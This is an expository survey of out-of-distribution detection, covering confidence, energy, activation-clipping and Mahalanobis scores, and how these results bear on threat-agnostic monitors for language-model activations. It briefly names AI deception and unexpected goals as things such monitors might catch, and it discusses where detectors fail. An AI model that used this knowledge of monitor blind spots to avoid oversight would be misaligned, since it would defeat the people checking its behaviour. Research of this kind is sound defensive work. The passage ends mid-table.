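# The Track Record of Out-of-Distribution Detection and What It Predicts for Detecting Novel Behavior in Language Models

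## The task: flagging inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier whose users also upload selfies. The classifier can only output dish labels, so without a further check it will label each selfie as some dish. An OOD detector adds that check and flags the selfie, so the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

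The deep-learning version of the problem dates from 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, described how learned systems do worse on unfamiliar data without signaling it. For example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings performs very poorly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. A few months later, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a very simple detector and a set of tests for judging it, and hundreds of papers have followed.

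Safety researchers have a further reason to care, because many monitors for AI systems are classifiers trained on examples of bad behavior. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says that developers may not know ahead of time what the dangerous failures look like. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, add that people who misuse AI systems have an incentive to be original, since familiar tricks are easier to block. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the task hard because nobody can model every possible unknown distribution. A detector that needs only examples of normal operation flags any departure from them, whatever the cause, so it might catch a failure nobody foresaw. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) extends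 this hope to deception by AI systems and goals that emerge unexpectedly. Whether such threat-agnostic detection works is an empirical question, and OOD detection is the longest-running test of it in deep learning.

### One image through a classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a neural network classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The second-to-last layer produces the features, a list of numbers that summarizes what the network has learned to use to tell the classes apart. ResNet-18, a common network of modest size, has 512 features. The last layer computes ten weighted sums of the features, one per class, and these raw scores are called logits.

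A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 148.4 for cat, 20.1 for dog and 1 for each of the others, which sum to 176.5. The classifier therefore gives cat a probability of 0.84 and dog 0.11.

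The ten probabilities always add up to one, and there is no eleventh output for "none of these". Whatever the picture shows, all the probability goes to the ten classes the network was trained on, and most of it can go to a single class for no good reason. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides popular detection methods into those that compute a score from the model's features and those that compute it from the logits or the resulting probabilities.

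### The same quantities in a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model then computes one logit for each token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities. Tokens correspond to an image classifier's pixels, activations to its features, and next-token probabilities to its class probabilities.

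The match is looser than it looks. An image classifier makes one prediction per photograph and has one obvious set of features to examine, whereas a language model yields activations at every layer and every token, and somebody has to choose among them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes one such choice in a monitor for agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. At step $t$ the monitor reads a single list of activations $h_t$, at the last token of the prompt before the agent acts, because every step has that token regardless of what the agent goes on to write. It then compares $h_t$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same activations in successful runs:

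$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t - \mu)/\sigma \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of activations in the list, so $z_t$ measures roughly how many standard deviations the activations lie from their usual values. A run's score is the highest score of any of its steps. The monitor is built without using any failed runs.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also fit detectors to the activations of normal examples alone. The method relies on the hypothesis that when the model does something anomalous, its internal behavior will be a statistical outlier. Such a detector can work without a list of threats, but only if that hypothesis holds.

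Classifiers and language models also differ in their outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten output classes, and apple isn't one of them, so a picture of an apple is clearly out of distribution. A language model can write any word, so there is no short list of classes to show which inputs fall outside its task.

### A score and a threshold

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for image detectors, defines a detector as a scoring function $S$ with a threshold $\lambda$. The detector flags an input $x$ as OOD if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and accepts it as in-distribution otherwise. Some papers score familiarity instead of strangeness, which only flips the sign. Nearly all the research is on the score. The threshold depends on how many false alarms an operator will tolerate, so it varies by use.

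Zhang and colleagues found that earlier papers, including influential ones, had never formally defined what makes data out-of-distribution (OOD). They proposed that one distribution is OOD relative to another when nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the other has almost none. Pictures of cars, together with the label "car", meet this condition relative to a collection of labeled animals. But the definition compares two distributions, and a detector usually has to judge one input at a time. A photo of a dog from a bizarre angle may be rarer than almost anything in CIFAR-10 and still belong to the same distribution. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection because an outlier can come from a low-probability region of the training distribution without any shift having occurred. In practice, researchers count an image as OOD if it comes from a different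 data set whose classes do not overlap with the training classes.

Related fields have their own names for nearly the same task. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one data set by class, for example by training on six of the ten digits and testing on the other four. Researchers in anomaly detection treat all the normal data as one class and don't need to classify it further. Safety researchers tend to use "anomaly detection" for all of these tasks.

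### What kind of difference, and how much

Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class the model has no label for. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks while its correct label stays the same. An apple from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with a hundred classes of its own, is a semantic shift for the CIFAR-10 classifier because none of its ten labels is correct. A blurred photograph of a dog is a covariate shift because the correct label is still "dog". If $P(X, Y)$ is the joint distribution of inputs and labels, covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ and, as a result, $P(X)$. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes. For example, a vision system may encounter a bicycle when it has no bicycle category, or it may encounter only familiar categories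 but at night.

Papers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred dog, and their answer decides what counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues say it should not, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog something new, and flagging it discards a classification that may well be right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by contrast, includes corrupted and restyled images of known classes among the inputs to detect. Yang and colleagues sensibly propose that a detector should flag inputs to which the model cannot generalize or to which its owners do not want it to generalize. By that standard, a photo-sorting program ought to handle blur, while a hospital might prefer software that rejects any scan that differs at all from its training data. Most of the image literature focuses on semantic shift.

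Shifts also vary in size. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set. Both collections show specific objects and come from the same larger pool of images, so they differ in little besides their classes. The far-OOD sets include handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). An image of a digit differs from one of a horse in low-level statistics as well as meaning, which gives a detector many more differences to use.

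The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly a convention. ImageNet, a much larger collection, has a thousand classes so diverse that it is hard to say which outside images are close to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the test sets by detector performance, calling the hard ones near and the easy ones far. This makes near-OOD harder on ImageNet by definition. On CIFAR-10 the grouping is based on image content, so a performance gap there is a real finding. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that papers use the terms differently and that near-OOD usually just means the difficult cases.

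### AUROC and FPR@95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 999 of every 1,000 inputs are normal, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers mostly report AUROC and FPR@95 instead.

AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous case scores as more anomalous than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0, though many papers write these as 50 and 100. Suppose four normal images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three anomalous images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The anomalous image scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one normal and one anomalous image. The exception is the pair with the normal image at 0.6 and the anomalous image at 0.4, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

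AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". At each threshold, a detector flags some share of the anomalous cases but also some share of the normal ones. The curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold falls.

| Flag every score of at least | Anomalous images caught | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
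| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The area under the full curve comes to 11/12 again.

AUROC covers every threshold, but an operator has to pick one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of normal cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. With only three anomalous images, catching 95% means catching all three. That takes a threshold of 0.4, at which the detector also flags one of the four normal images, the one that scored 0.6. The FPR@95 is therefore 25%.

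Papers differ on which group they call positive, and this changes FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues treat the anomalous cases as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat the normal cases as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of anomalous images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. In the small example, the detector would accept the anomalous image at 0.4, and the result would be 33% instead of 25%. Yang and colleagues also treat normal cases as positive, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same. AUROC is the same under either convention because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the same pairs in the right order. From here on, anomalous cases are the positive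 class, a higher score means a more anomalous case, and FPR@95 means the share of normal cases flagged.

Neither measure depends on how common anomalies are, which is convenient for comparing detectors but can badly mislead anyone who deploys one. If a detector with an FPR@95 of 5%, which would be an excellent result on many benchmarks, receives 100,000 inputs of which 100 are anomalous, it catches 95 of the anomalies. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, which is more than 50 false alarms for each anomaly it catches. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors with few false alarms because the operators who receive the warnings develop alarm fatigue.

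## Detectors based on the model's confidence

The simplest OOD detector treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input, using only the probabilities a classifier already computes. Most later detectors in this family try to improve on it. Some use the logits instead of the probabilities, and others alter the features before the network turns them into logits.

### Maximum softmax probability

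The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A lower MSP marks an input as more anomalous. With a threshold of 0.7, the cat photograph would pass, since its top probability is 0.84. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that a threshold on the softmax helps a network somewhat in rejecting unknown objects, but does not stop unrecognizable pictures that the network labels with confidence, called "fooling images". In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel made the threshold a standard baseline by testing it on images, text and speech.

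| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 0.75 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 0.80 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 0.61 |
| Clean English speech | The same speech with background noise | 0.98–1.00 |
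| Clean English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 |

The weblog result is the weakest, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that those texts are unusually close to the training data. The network in that test labels each word with its part of speech, and on the weblogs it gave its top label an average probability of 93%. In the speech tests, the researchers had to exclude the recognizer's blank symbol by hand before the remaining probabilities were informative, because the recognizer outputs the blank most of the time with high confidence.

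"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" warns that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is misleading when read in isolation. Its digit classifier gave random noise a probability of 91%, which, taken at face value, would mean that the noise was very probably a digit. Real digits usually scored even higher, however, so the MSP still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90. An MSP of 0.91 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of normal inputs.

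Another of their experiments shows a limit of MSP that changing the threshold cannot fix. They trained a second speech network whose error rate rose only from 29.69% on the ordinary test set to 30.43% on recordings distorted by noise. MSP averaged an AUROC of only 0.80 on this network, since the distortion barely changed the network's predictions. They also trained an extra module to distinguish clean recordings from ones with artificial noise, and it averaged 0.97 on other kinds of noise and on Chinese speech. So the network's internal features contained information about the difference that was mostly missing from its confidence.

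### Why confidence is not familiarity

Softmax only compares the known classes with each other. If every logit rises by the same amount $c$, the probabilities stay exactly as they were:

$$\frac{\exp(z_k + c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + c)} = \frac{\exp(c)\exp(z_k)}{\exp(c)\sum_j \exp(z_j)} = p_k$$

An input that weakly resembles one class and resembles the others even less can get the same top probability as a typical example of that class.

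Confidence can also grow as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common kind, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, the network computes only weighted sums plus constants. It therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

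Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The scaled input travels outward along a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, the logit for class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The lead of one class over another is then $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x$ plus a constant. Unless the two slopes are equal, the lead grows without limit and the top probability approaches 1. With two classes whose logits are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the top probability is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$. The network has learned nothing new about the input along the way.

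The theorem holds for almost every starting point, and its one condition, that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in a region, is very mild. But as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture can't be scaled forever. The theorem shows that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall with distance, but not that any particular set of unfamiliar photographs will get confident labels.

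Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do not have this flaw. In these networks, each class score is a weighted sum of terms like $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x - x_l\rVert^2)$, one for each training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and each of $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues proved this too. They concluded that processing a ReLU network's outputs afterwards cannot solve the problem, and instead trained networks to give even probabilities on noise images. Most of the field kept processing outputs, because this takes little compute and works on existing networks.

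### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the input

Liang and colleagues proposed the first well-known repair, ODIN, in 2017. It makes two changes to MSP. One is to divide every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$S_k(x; T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At the usual temperature of 1, the top probability depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next highest ones. At a very high temperature, such as the 1,000 that Liang and colleagues often used, it depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Raising the temperature can therefore change which of two images scores higher. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets a logit of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for the other eight classes, while an unfamiliar image gets 6 for one class and 2 for each of the other nine. At a temperature of 1, the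 dog scores 0.73 and the unfamiliar image 0.86, so MSP wrongly ranks the dog as less familiar. At 1,000, the dog scores 0.1008 and the unfamiliar image 0.1004, so the ranking is correct. Liang and colleagues show a real pair with the same pattern, a dog with a strong cat logit and an unfamiliar image whose lower logits are all close together.

The other change is to shift each pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the top probability:

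$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\max}(x; T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel. To a first approximation, the shift raises the log of the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for normal images than for unfamiliar ones with the same score, so the shift raises the scores of normal images more and separates the two groups.

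Liang and colleagues report the miss rate, which here means the share of anomalous images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on crops from a subset of ImageNet, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. It helped far less when the anomalous images were similar to the normal ones. For the same kind of network trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the remaining 20, ODIN cut the miss rate from 84.1% to 81.1%.

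ODIN also needed examples of what it was supposed to detect. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each anomalous data set to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gave the original method a separate $\varepsilon$ for each test set, and the newer version chooses it from normal data alone. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much, but the 4.3% still comes from a detector tuned on images from the same anomalous data set it was tested on.

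### Maximum logit

According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), follow-up studies traced ODIN's success to its temperature, which in effect turns the softmax score back into a comparison of logits. A simpler method is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit as the familiarity score. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this because MSP works poorly when a classifier has many similar classes. A network choosing among dozens of dog breeds may spread its probability over several of them, so the top probability is low even though the photograph plainly shows a dog. The top logit can stay high because logits don't have to add up to a fixed total.

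Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, the average AUROC barely moved, from 0.901 to 0.902. On Places365, which has 365 categories of scenes, it rose from 0.760 to 0.858. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) likewise found that softmax normalization noticeably weakens detection. It also found that the length of the feature vector, measured without reference to any class, works remarkably well as a familiarity score. In 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues) still started from the maximum logit and improved it by adding several of the next-highest logits.

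### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits. Their energy score is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The sum is the denominator of the softmax, the very quantity that the softmax divides away. A high energy marks an input as anomalous. Its negative, the log-sum-exp, measures familiarity. Three sets of logits from a three-class classifier show how the scores differ:

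| Logits | Top probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 8 | 0.965 | 12 | 12.04 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 0.965 | 5 | 5.04 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 0.333 | 12 | 13.10 |

The first two rows differ only by a constant 7 in every logit, so their MSP scores are the same, but their energy scores differ by 7. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph had a top probability of 1.0 and an image of a house number had 0.99, while their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

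The third row shows that the energy score measures the total evidence for the known classes, whichever class it favors. The classifier's output favors none of the three labels, yet the energy score rates this input as the most familiar of the three inputs. That is reasonable for a picture that strongly resembles several known classes. The log-sum-exp always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes the difference is at most 2.3, so the energy score and the maximum logit often rank inputs similarly.

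Across six unfamiliar data sets, the energy score cut the average miss rate of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on images of textures and house numbers. The method needed no tuning, because Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature made it worse. They also retrained the classifier to give high energy to a large collection of miscellaneous web images. This lowered the miss rate to 3.3%, but a detector built that way has learned from examples of abnormal inputs.

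Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score has a theoretical basis because it is aligned with the probability density of the data. They reason that training lowers the energy of training images. It tends to, because training raises the correct logit, which usually contributes most to the energy score. But the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing the loss. That number can be different for each image, so training does not force the energy to match the density of the data. Where the energy does track familiarity, this is a by-product of how networks happen to learn.

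Logit size is also a poor guide in the situation that Hein and colleagues analyzed. As an input moves outward along a line, the top logit and its lead over the others both grow, unless every class's logit has a slope of zero or less. When the top logit grows, the log-sum-exp rises too, so the input looks more and more familiar by the energy score.

### Clipping and pruning features: ReAct and ASH

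*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) found a similar problem in ordinary photographs. It compared the features that a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet produced for ImageNet images and for images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. On the ImageNet images, all the features had nearly the same average value. On the iNaturalist images, the averages varied much more, and a few were very large. The last layer multiplies these large values by its weights to compute the logits, so an image that doesn't strongly resemble any class can still get a large logit.

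ReAct clips every feature at a cap $c$ before the network computes the logits:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Suppose a logit is the sum of an image's features. A normal image with features 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 has a logit of 1.5, while an unfamiliar one with features 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0 has a logit of 5.3. Capping each feature at 1.0 lowers the unfamiliar image's logit to 1.3 and leaves the normal image's unchanged.

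Sun and colleagues set the cap at the 90th percentile of the features on normal data, after testing several percentiles on images of random noise. Combined with the energy score, this cap reduced the average miss rate on four unfamiliar data sets from 58.4% to 31.4%. The miss rate was 44.6% with the cap at the 99th percentile and 74.6% with it at the 65th, which was worse than with no clipping.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the spikes come partly from batch normalization, a step inside many networks that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the training data. Those statistics are wrong for unfamiliar images. When they recomputed the statistics from a batch of iNaturalist images, the spikes disappeared and the AUROC on that data set rose from 0.900 to 0.996. An operator couldn't use this as a detector, because it requires a batch already known to be anomalous. The result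 is good evidence that batch normalization contributes to the spikes in this network, but batch normalization cannot be the full explanation, because networks with other kinds of normalization also had erratic features on unfamiliar images, and ReAct helped on those networks too.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more drastic method called ASH, which keeps only an image's largest features and sets the rest, sometimes 90% or more, to zero. One version then multiplies the remaining features by $\exp(s_1/s_2)$, where $s_1$ is the sum of the features before pruning and $s_2$ is the sum afterwards. Another replaces them all with a single constant. Both versions then use the energy score to detect out-of-distribution images. On the same four data sets and the same type of network as ReAct, both had an average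 miss rate of about 23%. Pruning 90% of the features lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.1% to 75.0%.

The reason this works is not obvious. When Djurisic and colleagues replaced the surviving features with random numbers between 0 and 10, the miss rate at the best setting was 45.4%, compared with 58.4% for the plain energy score. So a good part of the information is in which features survive, regardless of their exact values.

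The multiplier is smaller for inputs whose activity is concentrated in a few features, a pattern Sun and colleagues saw in unfamiliar images. If the top tenth of the features holds half the total, $s_1/s_2$ is 2 and the features kept after pruning are multiplied by 7.4. If it holds 80%, they are multiplied by only 3.5. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that all of the benefit comes from the scaling and that the pruning makes detection worse.

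That conclusion has not held up everywhere. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that pruning separates the two groups better than scaling over a broad range of settings on three of four benchmarks, and that scaling fails in networks whose features can be negative. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) reports that many detectors tend to perform worse when moved to a different architecture. These repairs rely on regularities in how particular networks respond to unfamiliar images, so someone has to check whether a new network shares them.

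### Missing features and new features

All these scores start from features that the network learned in order to tell its own classes apart. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) discusses the familiarity hypothesis, which Dietterich and Guyer named in 2022. It holds that detectors therefore succeed mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In the paper's experiments on a CIFAR-10 classifier, unfamiliar images shrunk to fit were harder to detect than small crops from the same collections. Shrinking preserves an object's overall shape, and with it more of the features the classifier learned, while cropping destroys the shape. The result fits the hypothesis, but the crops may also have been easier to detect because they differed more from the training images in general. Liang and colleagues had earlier measured the statistical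 distance of such image sets from CIFAR-100, and the crops tended to be farther away.

If the hypothesis is right, the dangerous case is an input with all the usual features plus a new one, such as a horse with a horn. The evidence for "horse" is still strong, so the logits stay high. *COSTARR* (2025) uses the hypothesis to explain why detectors based on logits or softmax fail on inputs with unexpected features. The last layer gives little weight to features that do not help identify a class, so even a feature that responds to the horn may hardly affect the logit. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns of a worse case, in which the network never learned to encode the new feature. Detectors that rely only on familiar features then consistently miss the anomaly.

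## Detectors based on distance and density in feature space

A classifier's last layer can discard a lot of information. When a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into ten logits, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Detectors based on confidence miss changes in those directions. Detectors based on distance and density instead record where the features of normal data lie and flag any input whose features lie elsewhere.

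Researchers have applied these scores to language-model activations more often than any other scores. Each score depends on an assumption about the shape of normal data, and an assumption that fails for image features may also fail for activations.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance is a poor guide to what is unusual, because features vary by different amounts in different directions. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring distance from a mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Suppose normal data have their mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis, a variance of 0.25 along the second, and no correlation. The squared distance of a point $(a, b)$ is then

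$$\frac{a^2}{4} + \frac{b^2}{0.25}$$

The point (3, 0) is one and a half standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance is 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is three standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 9.

The best-known detector of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They run the training images through an ordinary trained classifier, collect the features $f(x)$, and average them within each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. Then they subtract from each image's features the mean of its class and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from what remains, pooling all the classes. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. The score of a new image is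 its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ has the same effect as dividing by 4 and 0.25 in the example. It also handles correlated features, by dividing along the directions that vary independently.

The assumption is that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same size, shape and orientation. Under that assumption, the log of a class's density at $f$ is

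$$-\tfrac{1}{2} f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \text{constant}$$

The opening term is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a classifier's last layer computes. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian. But the argument shows only that Gaussian features lead to this kind of classifier. Many non-Gaussian distributions also share a factor across classes that the softmax cancels, and they lead to the same kind of classifier.

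They also had empirical support, since assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. This suggests that the means and the covariance describe the borders between classes well, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the outer edges of the clouds, where a detector has to set its threshold.

### What the tuning added

The full detector has two more parts. As in ODIN, a tiny shift to every pixel makes the image look more familiar, in this case by reducing the distance to the nearest class:

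$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

The detector also computes a distance at several layers of the network, using separate means and a separate covariance for each layer, and takes a weighted sum of the distances. Lee and colleagues report what each part contributed for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers. Miss rates are again for a detector that accepts 95% of normal images.

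| Score | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| With the pixel shift | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| With both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The distance alone beat MSP but lost clearly to ODIN. Most of the final result depended on the two additions, which needed examples of outliers. Lee and colleagues chose the size of the pixel shift and the layer weights using a validation set with 1,000 images from each pair of normal and anomalous data sets. They fitted the weights with logistic regression, a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of image apart. As with ODIN, this inflates the result, because before the test on house numbers the detector had already learned from other house numbers which layers best distinguish them from normal images.

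Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector without those outliers, using adversarial images instead, which are normal images with small changes computed to fool the classifier. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the miss rate rose from 8.1% to 58.1% and the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.844, which was still better than MSP's 0.795. In some other pairings, the AUROC barely changed. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of scenes, it fell from 0.993 to 0.992. An operator who doesn't have the outliers can't tell how much tuning on them would help.

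The tuning data also affect comparisons between methods. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) replaced the Mahalanobis distance with another measure of the distance between distributions. It reports an average improvement in detection of 11.2% over the Mahalanobis method when both were tuned on outliers, but only 2.5% when both were tuned on adversarial images.

Most later work uses only the last set of features. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding lower layers to the Mahalanobis score of an ImageNet classifier lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.56.

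### Features that are not Gaussian

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian assumption in modern ImageNet classifiers, partly by measuring the lengths of feature vectors. Squared length is a sum over all the features, and one of the networks, SwinV2, has more than a thousand. In a Gaussian cloud, the random variations would largely average out, so the points of a class would have nearly equal lengths. SwinV2's lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. The spread of the features also differed considerably from class to class. A vision transformer trained with a particular mix of regularization and image augmentation came close to the Gaussian pattern, and the detector worked much better on it. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, the detector missed 31.3% with this network and 58.2% with SwinV2, even though SwinV2 was the more accurate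 classifier.

In SwinV2, images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were normal or not. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors often accept black or other single-color images, which cause little activity in the network. Scores based on logits tend to have the opposite bias, because short feature vectors usually produce small logits, which count as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

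Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This roughly halved the mismatch between the classes' spreads in SwinV2 and consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. The method still assumes that each class's features are roughly Gaussian, but the normalized features fit that assumption better.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

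Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels. The relative distance to a class is the squared distance to that class minus the squared distance to the overall cloud:

$$\text{RMD}_c(x) = M_c(x) - M_0(x)$$

The score is the input's smallest relative distance to any class. Apart from constants, it compares how well the input fits the best class with how well it fits the training data as a whole.

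Suppose two equally common classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 1 in each direction. The pooled data has its mean at (0, 0). Its variance is 10 in the first direction, because the class means differ in that direction, and 1 in the second.

| Features of the input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to overall cloud | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
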